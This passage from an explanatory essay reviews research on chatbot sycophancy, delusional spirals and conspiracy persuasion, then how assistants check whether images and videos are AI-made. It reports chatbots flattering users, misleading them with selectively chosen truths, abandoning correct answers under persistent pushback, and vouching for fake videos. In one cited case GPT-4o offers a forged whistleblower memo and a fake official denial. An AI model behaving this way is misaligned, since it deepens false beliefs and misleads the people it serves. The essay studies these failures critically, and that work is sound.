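A real chatbot could easily find suitable items for Martin, because there are plenty of proven fakes of the war. It could describe ten of them without mentioning how much footage reporters had confirmed, and Martin would find no error if he checked every sentence.

### When the user knows about the flattery

Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. This user estimates that frequency, π, from the replies while working out whether the claim is true. Far fewer of these users reached the wrong conclusion. But when the chatbot could invent evidence, the risk was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5. At values of 0.6 and above, the risk declined because constant agreement shows the user that the chatbot is sycophantic.

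A chatbot may agree with users to flatter them or because they are right. Suppose Martin knows that his chatbot always selects an item that supports his suspicion if it has one, and it gives him such an item. It could do this 84% of the time if the suspicion were true and 64% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 1.3, instead of 1.5 without selection, so he should give the item less weight but not ignore it. Even if he does, a run of misleading items can still strengthen a false suspicion by chance.

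When a user had been warned, selected truths misled them even more than invented claims did. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selection is harder to detect. A chatbot that sticks to the truth must sometimes tell the user something unwelcome, which makes it look impartial.

The remaining risk is small in absolute terms. An ideal reasoner who understands how the chatbot works and is 99% sure of a claim will be wrong no more than about 1% of the time. So at most about 1 in 100 warned users would become that sure of the false claim, averaged over the levels of sycophancy those users considered possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a slight increase matters when a chatbot has a billion users.

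Real people may do worse than the ideal. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025 and within weeks believed that he was "trapped in a false universe". His belief was somewhat like Leah's. His transcripts show that he came to suspect the chatbot of flattering him, but he still believed that his universe was false.

In other ways people are better placed than the simulated user, who has no other source of information and never checks anything. Martin, for example, can ask a relative who lives near the fighting. The simulation shows that a false belief can grow without laziness or wishful thinking, but it can't show how often this happens. The 50% to 70% it uses as a realistic level of sycophancy comes from tests by Fanous and colleagues, in which language models gave up a correct answer much less often than that.

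### An experiment with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths tested a similar idea on people. Their theory concerns a chatbot that makes up examples to fit whatever hypothesis the user has just stated. If h is a hypothesis, d₀ the evidence the user started with and d₁ the chatbot's example, then

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

where p(h | d₀) is the user's belief in h given the starting evidence, and the average is taken over the hypotheses the user might state and the examples that might follow. On average, then, users get no closer to the truth. Each individual, however, keeps seeing examples that fit the stated hypothesis and becomes surer of it.

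In the experiment, 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. Over three rounds, they stated a hypothesis, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". A sequence like 8-10-12 fits that guess, so they learn nothing from it, whereas 2-8-14 shows that the guess is wrong.

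| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on how to choose (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Ordinary GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as a chatbot instructed to confirm participants' guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. They also became less confident, which was appropriate because most of the guesses were wrong. Among people whose chatbot was instructed to praise them warmly but not told which sequences to choose, 11.8% found the rule. This suggests that the choice of sequences matters at least as much as the flattery.

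The contrast between random sequences and ordinary GPT-5.1 is large and clear, but some of the other contrasts are not. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance. About 16% of the people who saw random sequences never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming ones, which may distort the comparison of confidence. Participants also had little at stake in a number puzzle.

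Still, Martin makes a similar request when he asks for more signs that war footage is fake. A chatbot that obliges will give him examples that fit his belief. He would learn more from a random selection of clips from the war, with what is known about each.

### Chatbots that argue for a conspiracy theory

The number experiment involved no false claims, but Costello and colleagues tested belief in conspiracy theories in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 on the belief scale. A chatbot then argued for or against it. The chatbot was instructed to persuade, which makes this different from ordinary sycophancy, but the study shows what can happen when a fluent chatbot takes the side of someone who half believes something.

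| Chatbot | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

All these chatbots, except the version of GPT-4o with the accuracy instruction, were allowed to invent evidence. GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference, since the standard version tried to argue for the theory in 97% of conversations.

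The truth had some advantages that don't show up in these averages. In the experiment without safeguards, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The damage was also reversible. Afterwards, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot corrected its false claims, which would not happen for Martin at home. In the same experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started.

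People were also more careful about what they would post than about what they believed. In the experiment with the newer models, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after a debunking conversation. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share rose by about 9 points, which could have been due to chance.

The accuracy instruction removed nearly two-thirds of the rise in belief without clearly weakening the arguments against the theories. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to support the theory, it didn't, and it often argued against it once it began to list accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in that 15%. Even when GPT-4o did support the theory, it was only 64% as effective as it was without the instruction.

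Most of what remained seems to be paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. With the accuracy instruction, the share of claims supporting a theory that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, but belief still rose, by 5.1 points even in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims. This is the real-world counterpart of the selective chatbot in the model by Chandra and colleagues. A chatbot could tell Martin that a news agency withdrew a doctored photograph, that an army shared footage from a video game, and that anyone can now generate a bombed street in minutes. All of that could be true without showing that the rest of the footage is fake.

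GPT-5.2 had the same instruction to support the theory and the same permission to lie as the other models, but it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in 15.6%. Belief fell by 14.0 points among people who were supposed to hear the case for their theory. Only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims were false when it was told to support the theory, compared with 40.7% for Claude, 82.1% for Grok and 88.6% for Gemini. Claude raised belief at least as much as Grok and Gemini with far fewer falsehoods, another sign that persuasion doesn't depend on lying. GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly won't argue for such theories when told to, though newer models have since replaced all four.

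The paper is inconsistent about which kind of chatbot people preferred. In the experiment without safeguards, participants rated the strength of the arguments at 4.11 out of 5 for the chatbot that supported their theory and 3.84 for the one that opposed it. They also found the supportive chatbot more informative and more collaborative, and no more biased. Results with standard GPT-4o were similar, and the paper's abstract and discussion are consistent with these findings. But a paragraph that pools all four experiments reports higher ratings for the chatbot that argued against the theory, by 0.23 standard deviations overall and 0.09 for trust in AI. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. It may be a mistake, because 0.09 is also the supportive chatbot's trust advantage in each of the two GPT-4o experiments. The separate results are reported in more detail and deserve more weight, and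 they fit the finding of Rathje and colleagues that people rate agreeable chatbots highly.

### What happens over months of conversation

These experiments lasted minutes, but some people talk to a chatbot for months. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers obtained many of the logs through a support group. They had a language model label each message for 28 kinds of behaviour, and in a sample they checked, its labels agreed with their own 77.9% of the time.

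The chatbots were sycophantic in most of their messages, though the paper gives the share as more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. In 37.5% of their messages, they attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas. One told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The chatbots also sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs. About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, and about half involved the idea that the chatbot was conscious. Three of the 19 users felt that someone was watching them, which is the theme closest to Leah's.

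In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied how users and chatbots influenced each other, using what appear to be the same people's logs. They labelled a message as endorsing a delusion if it appeared to express belief in something impossible or highly implausible. This label is not a diagnosis. It applied to 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users' messages.

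The researchers then modelled how each delusional message changed the odds that later messages would be delusional too. In their model, a message's influence is strongest at first and then fades, and the influence of several messages in quick succession adds up. The table shows the strength of the initial jump, the number of turns it takes to fade by half, and the average built-up influence. Strength and average are in log-odds, where 0 means no influence and 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

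| Direction of influence | Initial strength | Half-life, in turns | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages on the chatbot's | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot's messages on the user's | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User's earlier messages on their later ones | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect soon faded. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect overall, on average roughly tripling the odds that its next message would be delusional. This makes sense because a model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. Once it has agreed that the news is staged, its next reply has to fit with that, so agreeing even once can have lasting effects.

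Timing alone can't prove that the chatbots caused anything. Mehta and colleagues found that a model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one in which chatbots had no effect on users. But something the logs don't record, such as a sleepless week, could have affected the user's messages and, through them, the chatbot's. The 19 people had also come forward because they felt harmed, so the results don't show how often this happens to ordinary users. Most of the conversations whose chatbot model is known were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT.

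Two papers offer some more direct evidence that a chatbot's behaviour can be changed partway through such a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes an exchange in which a user kept insisting that the model Qwen 3 32B was conscious. The model hedged at first, but as the user pushed back, its internal activity shifted away from the pattern typical of a helpful assistant and it began to reinforce the user's delusion. When the researchers reran the conversation and limited that shift, the model no longer reinforced the delusion. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that long conversations could amplify delusion-related language, and that giving the chatbot a score for such language at each turn reduced or reversed the effect.

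### What audits show about older and newer chatbots

Chatbots usually do better when someone asks a single question. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories in late 2024, as a casually curious person might. The chatbots generally countered the theories with facts. They did so slightly more often when the question assumed that the theory was true (78%) than when it was neutral (73%), the opposite of what one would expect from sycophancy.

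The chatbots handled the September 11 attacks well but were less consistent about the recent claim that the attempt to kill Donald Trump was staged. On the Kennedy assassination, they often presented conspiracy theories and the official findings as equals. One ChatGPT reply started with theories about the assassination, "including the idea that the CIA was involved", before it named Lee Harvey Oswald. It then said there was no concrete evidence of CIA involvement, but FitzGerald and colleagues argue that such an opening prepares a suspicious reader to doubt the correction. Grok's "Fun Mode" sent users to websites that promote September 11 theories. All of these models are now obsolete, and the audit didn't include follow-up questions.

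Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested longer exchanges in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. A language model played a troubled or suspicious user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, and two research assistants graded every reply. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, including sycophancy and reinforcing delusions. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic remark per turn and seldom pushed back.

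In a conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo as a "thought experiment". It then said the result looked like a real leak and offered to add a fake official denial. This would have given a suspicious user both encouragement and forged evidence.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that the same model can behave differently through the developer channel than in the ordinary interface, which bears on OpenAI's objection to Full Fact's trial. GPT-4o behaved much worse through the developer channel, but GPT-5 behaved somewhat better, so a test in one channel can't replace a test in the other. Results also changed over time. GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the developer channel in August 2025, and two months later the ratio had reversed.

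Newer models flatter less in some ways. *DelusionEval* (2026) scores chatbots on several of the behaviours that Moore and colleagues looked for, and a higher score means the chatbot shows more of that behaviour.

| Model | Affirming the user | Claiming grand significance | Dismissing counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 45.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.7 | 6.7 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.8 | 22.3 | 1.0 |
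| Gemini 3.1 Pro (minimal setting) | 82.8 | 33.3 | 4.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 76.6 | 49.1 | 6.9 |

GPT-5.4 has largely stopped telling users that their ideas are momentous, while Grok 4.20 scores slightly higher than GPT-4o for doing so. All the newer models still affirm users a great deal. That may be harmless when a user like Joan asks a sensible question, but it is risky with someone like Leah.

Newer models have the most trouble with a user who won't give up. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays someone who is persistently wrong and adapts its objections for up to 25 turns. Depending on the model and the scenario, chatbots abandoned the correct position within five turns in 0% to 57% of cases, and within 25 turns in 20% to 97%. Some of the models write out their reasoning before they reply. In 50% to 89% of the analysed turns where such a model gave in, its reasoning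 still contained the correct position, so ignorance was usually not the cause. If Martin asks once whether all the footage is fake, he will probably get a sound answer, but if he argues all evening, he may get the chatbot to agree with him.

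## How an assistant can check whether something is real

An assistant that sticks to its answer is only useful if the answer is right. When Joan sends a clip, the assistant can look for a signed record in the file or a hidden signal in the picture, run detection software, or examine the picture itself. It can also look for evidence outside the clip, such as an earlier copy or footage from a second camera. The fact-checks of autumn 2026 relied mostly on outside evidence.

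### Provenance data

Provenance data is a signed record, attached to a file, of how the file was made and edited. The main open standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and its records are called Content Credentials. Camera makers, news organisations and AI companies all use the standard, so a record can be evidence either that a photograph is genuine or that an AI tool generated it.

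An assistant needs the file itself to check its C2PA record. OpenAI offers developers a service that takes a file and returns whether it contains such a record, whether the signature is trusted, who issued it, and which model made the image and when. An assistant with access to a service like this could run the check while it answers.

But these records are easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that a screenshot, an upload or a change of file format can remove them. Joan's clip may have passed through several apps before it reached her, in which case its record is probably gone. Even an intact record describes the file, not the caption. Someone can post a photograph of a 2020 fire as one from this week even if it carries the camera's signature.

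### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal that a generating tool places in its output so that software can recognise it later. SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, puts the signal into the image or sound itself, so it can survive a screenshot or a light crop, though heavy cropping or compression may destroy it. OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July. OpenAI's public tool, Verify, accepts an image, an audio file or a PDF and reports whether it finds a C2PA record or watermark from OpenAI.

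Each company's tool reads only that company's marks. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) quotes a Google help page saying that Gemini recognises only content from Google's tools, even though other companies now use SynthID. An assistant may therefore have to try several tools. Verify doesn't accept video, so Lead Stories gave it a still from the bear clip, and it found a watermark.

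A watermark also doesn't show how much of a picture AI made. On 28 November 2026 Ro Khanna, a member of the US Congress, posted a photograph of himself and his father watching football on television. Verify found a SynthID watermark in it. Khanna explained that he had used AI to blur some family photographs in the room, and posted another version with those photographs blocked out. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) reports that Verify found no watermark in this second version, and that the detection software Hive Moderation rated it unlikely to be AI-generated.

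Lead Stories took the missing watermark as a sign that no OpenAI tool had processed the second version. That goes further than OpenAI's guidance, which lists many ways a marked file can lose its signal. Khanna's explanation is convincing mainly because the second picture shows the same room and fits his account of what he changed.

The wording "made or edited" leaves the same question open. When Lead Stories checked a picture of Bill Clinton, Barack Obama and Jeffrey Epstein together at sunset, a tool indicated that it had been made or edited with Google's AI. *FAKE 'Maui Sunset' Photo Shows Clinton, Obama And Epstein Together* (2026) adds that there were no matching news reports and no sign of an authentic version, which makes an edited original much less likely.

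### Why a missing watermark shows little

A watermark is strong evidence that an AI tool processed a file, but its absence is weak evidence that none did. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it was extending its watermarking to ChatGPT's text in the EU, using a method that slightly steers the model's random choices between words. OpenAI tested the detector with a setting that flags 1% of unmarked text by mistake. It recognised 69.0% of marked text in Spanish, the best result among 24 languages, and 42.2% in Romanian, the worst.

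In Spanish, then, the detector is 69 times as likely to flag marked text as unmarked text, and about a third as likely to leave it unflagged (31% against 99%). But text from other companies' models doesn't carry this mark. If only a quarter of the AI-written text a user sees is marked, the detector would flag about 18% of all the AI text and 1% of the human text. If the user started at 50%, a flag would raise the probability that a text is AI-written to 95%, while the absence of a flag would lower it only to 45%.

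The same reasoning applies to pictures and video, where many fakes come from tools whose marks a given checker can't detect. Joan's assistant probably couldn't run the text check, because OpenAI restricts its text detector to approved institutions.

### Detection software

Detection software looks for patterns typical of generated material, so it doesn't need a mark. The user uploads a file and gets a score. Hive gave the bear clip a 92.7% likelihood of being AI-generated. For a clip of a ship disappearing under a huge wave, Hive also named ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2 as the probable source, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows A Ship Swamped By A Massive Wave* (2026).

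A detector's scores can vary widely within a single clip. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of Susan Dell Dancing Was AI-Generated* (2026) examines a video of the philanthropist that one X user had posted with the words "this isn't AI". Sightengine, another detector, rated the start of the clip only 4% likely to be AI-generated, but its score quickly rose to 99%. Its separate deepfake score stayed mostly below 30% but reached 96% at a point where the face was visible, because that test checks for manipulated faces. Someone who tested only the opening could have concluded that the clip was real.

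Detectors can also miss a fake. In November 2026, a video spread of a woman falling from a gym window after stumbling on a treadmill. Hive, Sightengine and a SynthID check all found no sign of AI. Lead Stories' *FAKE 2026 Video Based On 2024 Indonesian Incident* (2026) compared it with security footage of the real accident and established that the video was AI-generated.

Even a good detector is often wrong when it flags something in a feed where fakes are rare. Suppose that 5% of clips are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of the fakes but also flags 10% of the real clips. Out of 1,000 clips, 50 are fake, and the detector flags 45 of them. The other 950 are real, and it flags 95 of those. Only 45 of the 140 flagged clips, about 32%, are fake. An assistant that repeated the detector's verdict as fact would be wrong about roughly two-thirds of the flagged clips.

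A second source can change this figure a great deal, depending on the source. The table starts from a flagged clip and uses a made-up ratio for the outside evidence, assuming it is thirty times as likely if the clip is real as if it is fake, or the reverse.

| What the assistant finds next | Chance that the flagged clip is fake |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 32% |
| A second detector, just as accurate but with independent errors, also flags it | 81% |
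| The same second detector does not flag it | 5% |
| A second detector that always makes the same mistakes as the first also flags it | 32% |
| An earlier copy that its uploader labelled as AI | 93% |
| A reporter's own pictures of the same event | 2% |

Two detectors are probably only partly independent, because heavy compression can confuse both. Evidence such as an earlier copy or a reporter's pictures doesn't depend on how the pixels look, so it is more likely than a second detector to reveal the first one's mistakes.

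### The chatbot's own look at a picture

A chatbot that accepts images can also give an opinion on whether one is real just by looking at it. People are only moderately good at this, and chatbots have sometimes been much worse. In *AI Fools Itself*, written for the news-rating company NewsGuard, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) used Sora to make 20 videos, each based on a false claim, and removed the visible logo with a free tool. They then asked three chatbots whether each video was real and whether it was AI-generated, for 40 questions per chatbot.

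| Chatbot | Failures without the logo | Failures with the logo | Answers that disclosed it can't detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

When Grok was shown a video that still had the Sora logo, it attributed the video to "Sora News", which doesn't exist. An OpenAI spokesperson told Chomnalez and Marchl that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT almost never told users this.

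The test behind these failure rates included no real videos, so a chatbot that called everything fake would have had a perfect score. Refusing to answer also counted as a failure, although it may be the most honest response from a chatbot that can't tell. The models have also changed since the test. Still, the result shows that these chatbots often vouched for videos they had no means of judging.

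In a more recent case, from September 2026, chatbots disagreed about an altered photograph of Donald Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reports that Grok repeatedly called the picture authentic and defended odd details, such as the utensils in Elon Musk's hand. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Microsoft's Copilot said there wasn't enough evidence. Gizmodo compared the picture with the original from the photo agency Getty, which is a better test than a chatbot's opinion.

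Chatbots also call real material fake, as Grok did with genuine clips of Netanyahu. They can also create discrepancies that make people suspicious. In September 2025, X users asked Grok to "enhance" FBI images of the suspect in the killing of Charlie Kirk. PolitiFact reports that Grok changed some of his facial features. Other users then compared the result with his mugshot and concluded that the pictures showed two different men. An assistant should therefore examine the original image, never an AI-enhanced version.

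### Evidence from outside the clip

In September 2026 a video spread in which the American vice president, JD Vance, seemed to tell voters that "things are bad" and ask for a second chance. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of JD Vance Asking For 'Another Chance'* (2026) traces it to a TikTok account that labelled it as AI-generated and posted it almost five hours before the copy on X. AI detectors were less helpful, because only some of their results pointed to AI. The video also differed visibly from Vance's real appearances, including a couch with a heart around it on the wall behind him.

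But Vance really had used a similar phrase. In an appearance at an All-In podcast summit, published five days earlier, he asked voters to "give us another chance" after listing what he saw as the government's achievements. An assistant therefore has to check the clip and the statement separately. If it had searched only for the words, it might have concluded that the clip was real, and if it had answered only "fake", Joan might have thought that he had said nothing of the kind.

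An assistant can settle some questions about a video by finding its earliest copy, without judging whether AI made it. In November 2026 people shared a video of red lights in the sky as footage of a suspected drone incident at a US air base in Suffolk on 13 November, but Full Fact's *Video of red lights in the sky predates suspected drone incident* (2026) points out that the video was older than the incident. The clip itself may also contain clues to an earlier copy. The Dell video carried the names of two Instagram accounts, and both had described it as AI-made in their own posts. Copies of the ship video with AI labels had been online since at least March.

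This method fails when the first uploader added no label or when a search can't find the original. One copy of the treadmill video was a mirror image of another, which can make matching harder. Lead Stories found no copy from before mid-November 2026, but that doesn't prove that none exists. The decisive evidence was the original security footage from a gym in Pontianak, Indonesia, in June 2024, which was blurry and partly blocked, while the fake was clear. Court announcements also contradicted the video's story. The narrator gave the victim a false name, and the post claimed that the gym had to pay £500,000, but the actual settlement was about £9,400.

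The accident in Pontianak was real but the video was fake, and this combination is common. For example, EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that viral photographs of Maduro under guard were AI-generated, although US forces had captured him. Major events attract fakes, so a fake picture of an event is hardly evidence that it didn't happen, though it isn't evidence that it did either. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) concerns an AI image of an unconfirmed robbery during riots in France. Showing that the image was fake didn't establish whether the robbery had happened.

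The people in a picture can sometimes help, as Khanna did, but they may also have reasons to lie. A politician risks little by denying that a picture is real without offering proof, which is why the liar's dividend exists. An original file or a second picture is stronger evidence because other people can examine it.

Independent reporters can check some things that an assistant can't. On the first day of the 2026 Iran war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 160 children and five staff. Social media posts claimed that the footage came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the Persian-language fact-checking service Factnameh traced key footage to the school. Grok then cited these findings repeatedly. Over the first 40 days of the war, it mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages.

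ASL19, which publishes Factnameh, looked only at replies that mentioned Factnameh, so the article doesn't show how often Grok was right about the war. Martin would be right to treat all the replies that cite Factnameh as a single source, because they aren't independent of it. He could still examine how Factnameh matched the footage to the school.

### People who ask a chatbot to check a post

Many people just ask a chatbot instead. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault and colleagues analysed about 1.7 million English-language fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. When both chatbots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other false.

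Professional fact-checkers often disagree too. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites the latest version of an analysis by Renault and colleagues, in which Grok agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9% of ratings for 188 posts, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 59.3%. In an earlier version with 100 posts, the gap was wider, at 54.5% and 64.0%. Low agreement therefore doesn't directly measure Grok's errors, because some posts are hard for anyone to rate.

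In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that chatbot fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks did in other studies. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions depended on their political party.

Wack and Warren studied what people asked Grok about in 47,899 requests from January and February 2026. Of the posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. If those ratings are roughly right, people doubt true posts about as often as false ones. When Perplexity checked a sample, its verdicts matched 84% of Grok's "true" ratings and 80% of its "false" ones, among the posts it could resolve.

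Fact-checks that confirm something are harder to find than ones that debunk it. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of verdicts in a collection from 39 professional fact-checking organisations were "true". Users of X write Community Notes to correct posts, and X never displays a note whose verdict is that a post is accurate. So an assistant may find no fact-check of Joan's clip even if the clip is genuine, and it would be a mistake to treat the lack of one as suspicious.

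Only 5% of the answers were about whether an image or video was authentic. The share across all of Grok's answers may be higher, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "is this true" but not "is this AI" or "is this real". The answers were hard to check, since only 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches.

Chatbots do better with written claims that they can look up. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about false Russian, Chinese and Iranian stories. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search engine results did. Some failed answers included a useful caution too late, such as one from Meta AI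 that didn't mention a lack of official confirmation until its sixth paragraph.

An earlier audit, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that good evidence improved the answers of 15 models tested on more than 6,000 political claims. Similarly, in Full Fact's trial, several chatbots corrected themselves after the charity published its article, but others still repeated the error. Indicator, a publication that tracks requests to Grok, reasonably advises against relying on it for a single answer about breaking news or war footage, though Grok's answers may be right more often than wrong overall.

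### Events after the training date

A chatbot that hasn't searched may deny that a recent event happened, as ChatGPT and Perplexity did with Maduro's capture. According to CJR, a Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which led the model to devote fewer resources to it. A chatbot can also make a new error while correcting an old one. After Full Fact published an article about Zohran Mamdani, Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to him, then claimed that he wasn't the mayor of New York. Mamdani was the mayor, and outdated training data may explain the mistake.

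A model whose training ended in 2024 has no record of an event in January 2026, whether or not it happened, so the missing record is not evidence either way. An assistant has no basis for denying the event until it has searched, however unlikely the event seems.

### Why a wrong "that is fake" does special harm

If an assistant wrongly tells Martin that a genuine clip is AI-generated, it also damages his trust in whoever published the clip. Suppose he gives a broadcaster an even chance of being honest. As in the earlier example, an honest broadcaster vouches for 5% of fakes by mistake, and a dishonest one vouches for all of them. The broadcaster vouches for the clip, but Martin believes the assistant and becomes certain that the clip is fake. His trust in the broadcaster should fall from 50% to about 5%. Even Joan's trust, which started at 90%, would fall to 31%. Martin will discount the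 broadcaster's other footage too, including footage that could have shown him he was wrong.

He is also unlikely to discover the mistake. If the assistant had called the clip real, he would have looked for flaws, but he has no reason to question an answer he already agreed with. And if he didn't count the assistant among the sources he distrusts, he will take its answer as independent confirmation, even when it is based only on a glance at the picture.

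Calling everything real wouldn't protect him. If the assistant vouches for a fake and he finds out, he may distrust it as he does the broadcasters. Copilot's answer about the dinner photograph avoided both risks, although it would have counted as a failure in the NewsGuard test.

For Leah, an assistant that denies a real event could be worse than one that misjudges a clip. If it insists that something on every front page never happened, she can't see that it merely failed to search, and the denial fits her belief that someone generates the news for her.

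## Whether an assistant should try to change the user's mind

Suppose the footage that Martin calls fake is genuine. An assistant could argue with him until he accepts that it's real, set out the evidence and leave the conclusion to him, ask questions that make him examine his reasons, or answer only what he asked. The debunking experiments show that argument can weaken beliefs like his, but they don't settle whether an assistant should argue with someone who hasn't asked to have his mind changed.

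### The case for arguing

People who favour active debunking point out that false beliefs that events were staged hurt real people. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012, people who thought the shooting was a hoax harassed the children's parents for years. If a few minutes of conversation could have made some of them less sure, it is hard to see why an assistant should have held back. When an assistant does hold back, the user will still come across posts, and perhaps other chatbots, arguing that the event was staged.

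Mistakes also seem rare. In the automated fact-check of the theories that Americans named, false theories outnumbered true ones by about 45 to 1. At that ratio, arguing against all of them would do net harm only if pushing someone away from the truth did more than about 45 times as much harm as pushing someone towards it did good.

That figure is too generous, though. The fact-check relied on published information, so it would have rated a real plot as false if nobody had exposed it yet. A similar check in 1971, a year before the press revealed the Tuskegee study, would have rated a true suspicion about the US Public Health Service as false. Suspicions about this week's events are also more likely to be true than suspicions about the moon landing. When a user asks about a single clip, as Joan did, the assistant can't know whether there is a false theory to argue against until it has found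 out whether the clip is real.

### Consent and scale

One objection to active debunking is that the user hasn't agreed to it. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that even the participants in the 2024 debunking experiments, who had signed up for a study, thought the AI was neutral. Martin, who opened an app to ask about a video, has consented to even less.

The obvious reply to this objection is for the assistant to tell Martin that it is trying to change his mind. Participants who knew the chatbot's aim in advance still changed their minds, so a developer can't easily argue that persuasion has to be covert to work. But disclosure answers the objection only if it comes in the conversation, where Martin can decline, and not just in the terms of service.

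The other objection concerns power. A few companies' models answer questions from a large part of the world, and each model will tend to make the same mistake with everyone, so it can mislead far more people than one person who argues badly. Facebook made a mistake on this scale when it treated an open question as settled for all its users at once. In February 2021 it began removing posts claiming that people had made the virus that causes COVID-19. It stopped in May, as the American government reopened the question of the virus's origin, which is still in dispute.

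OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) favors AI whose benefits and control are not "concentrated in the hands of a few". A company that chose conclusions for its users, even good ones, and trained a model to argue for them would work against that preference.

Defenders of debunking can fairly answer that an assistant with a billion users influences beliefs even when it stays neutral, but the kind of influence still matters. An assistant that follows the evidence will confirm some suspicions, undermine others, and change its answer when the evidence changes, while one with a fixed conclusion pushes everyone toward that conclusion even after it turns out to be wrong.

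### What training for persuasion does to accuracy

There is also evidence that making a model more persuasive can make it less truthful. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers varied the models' size, instructions and training, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims.

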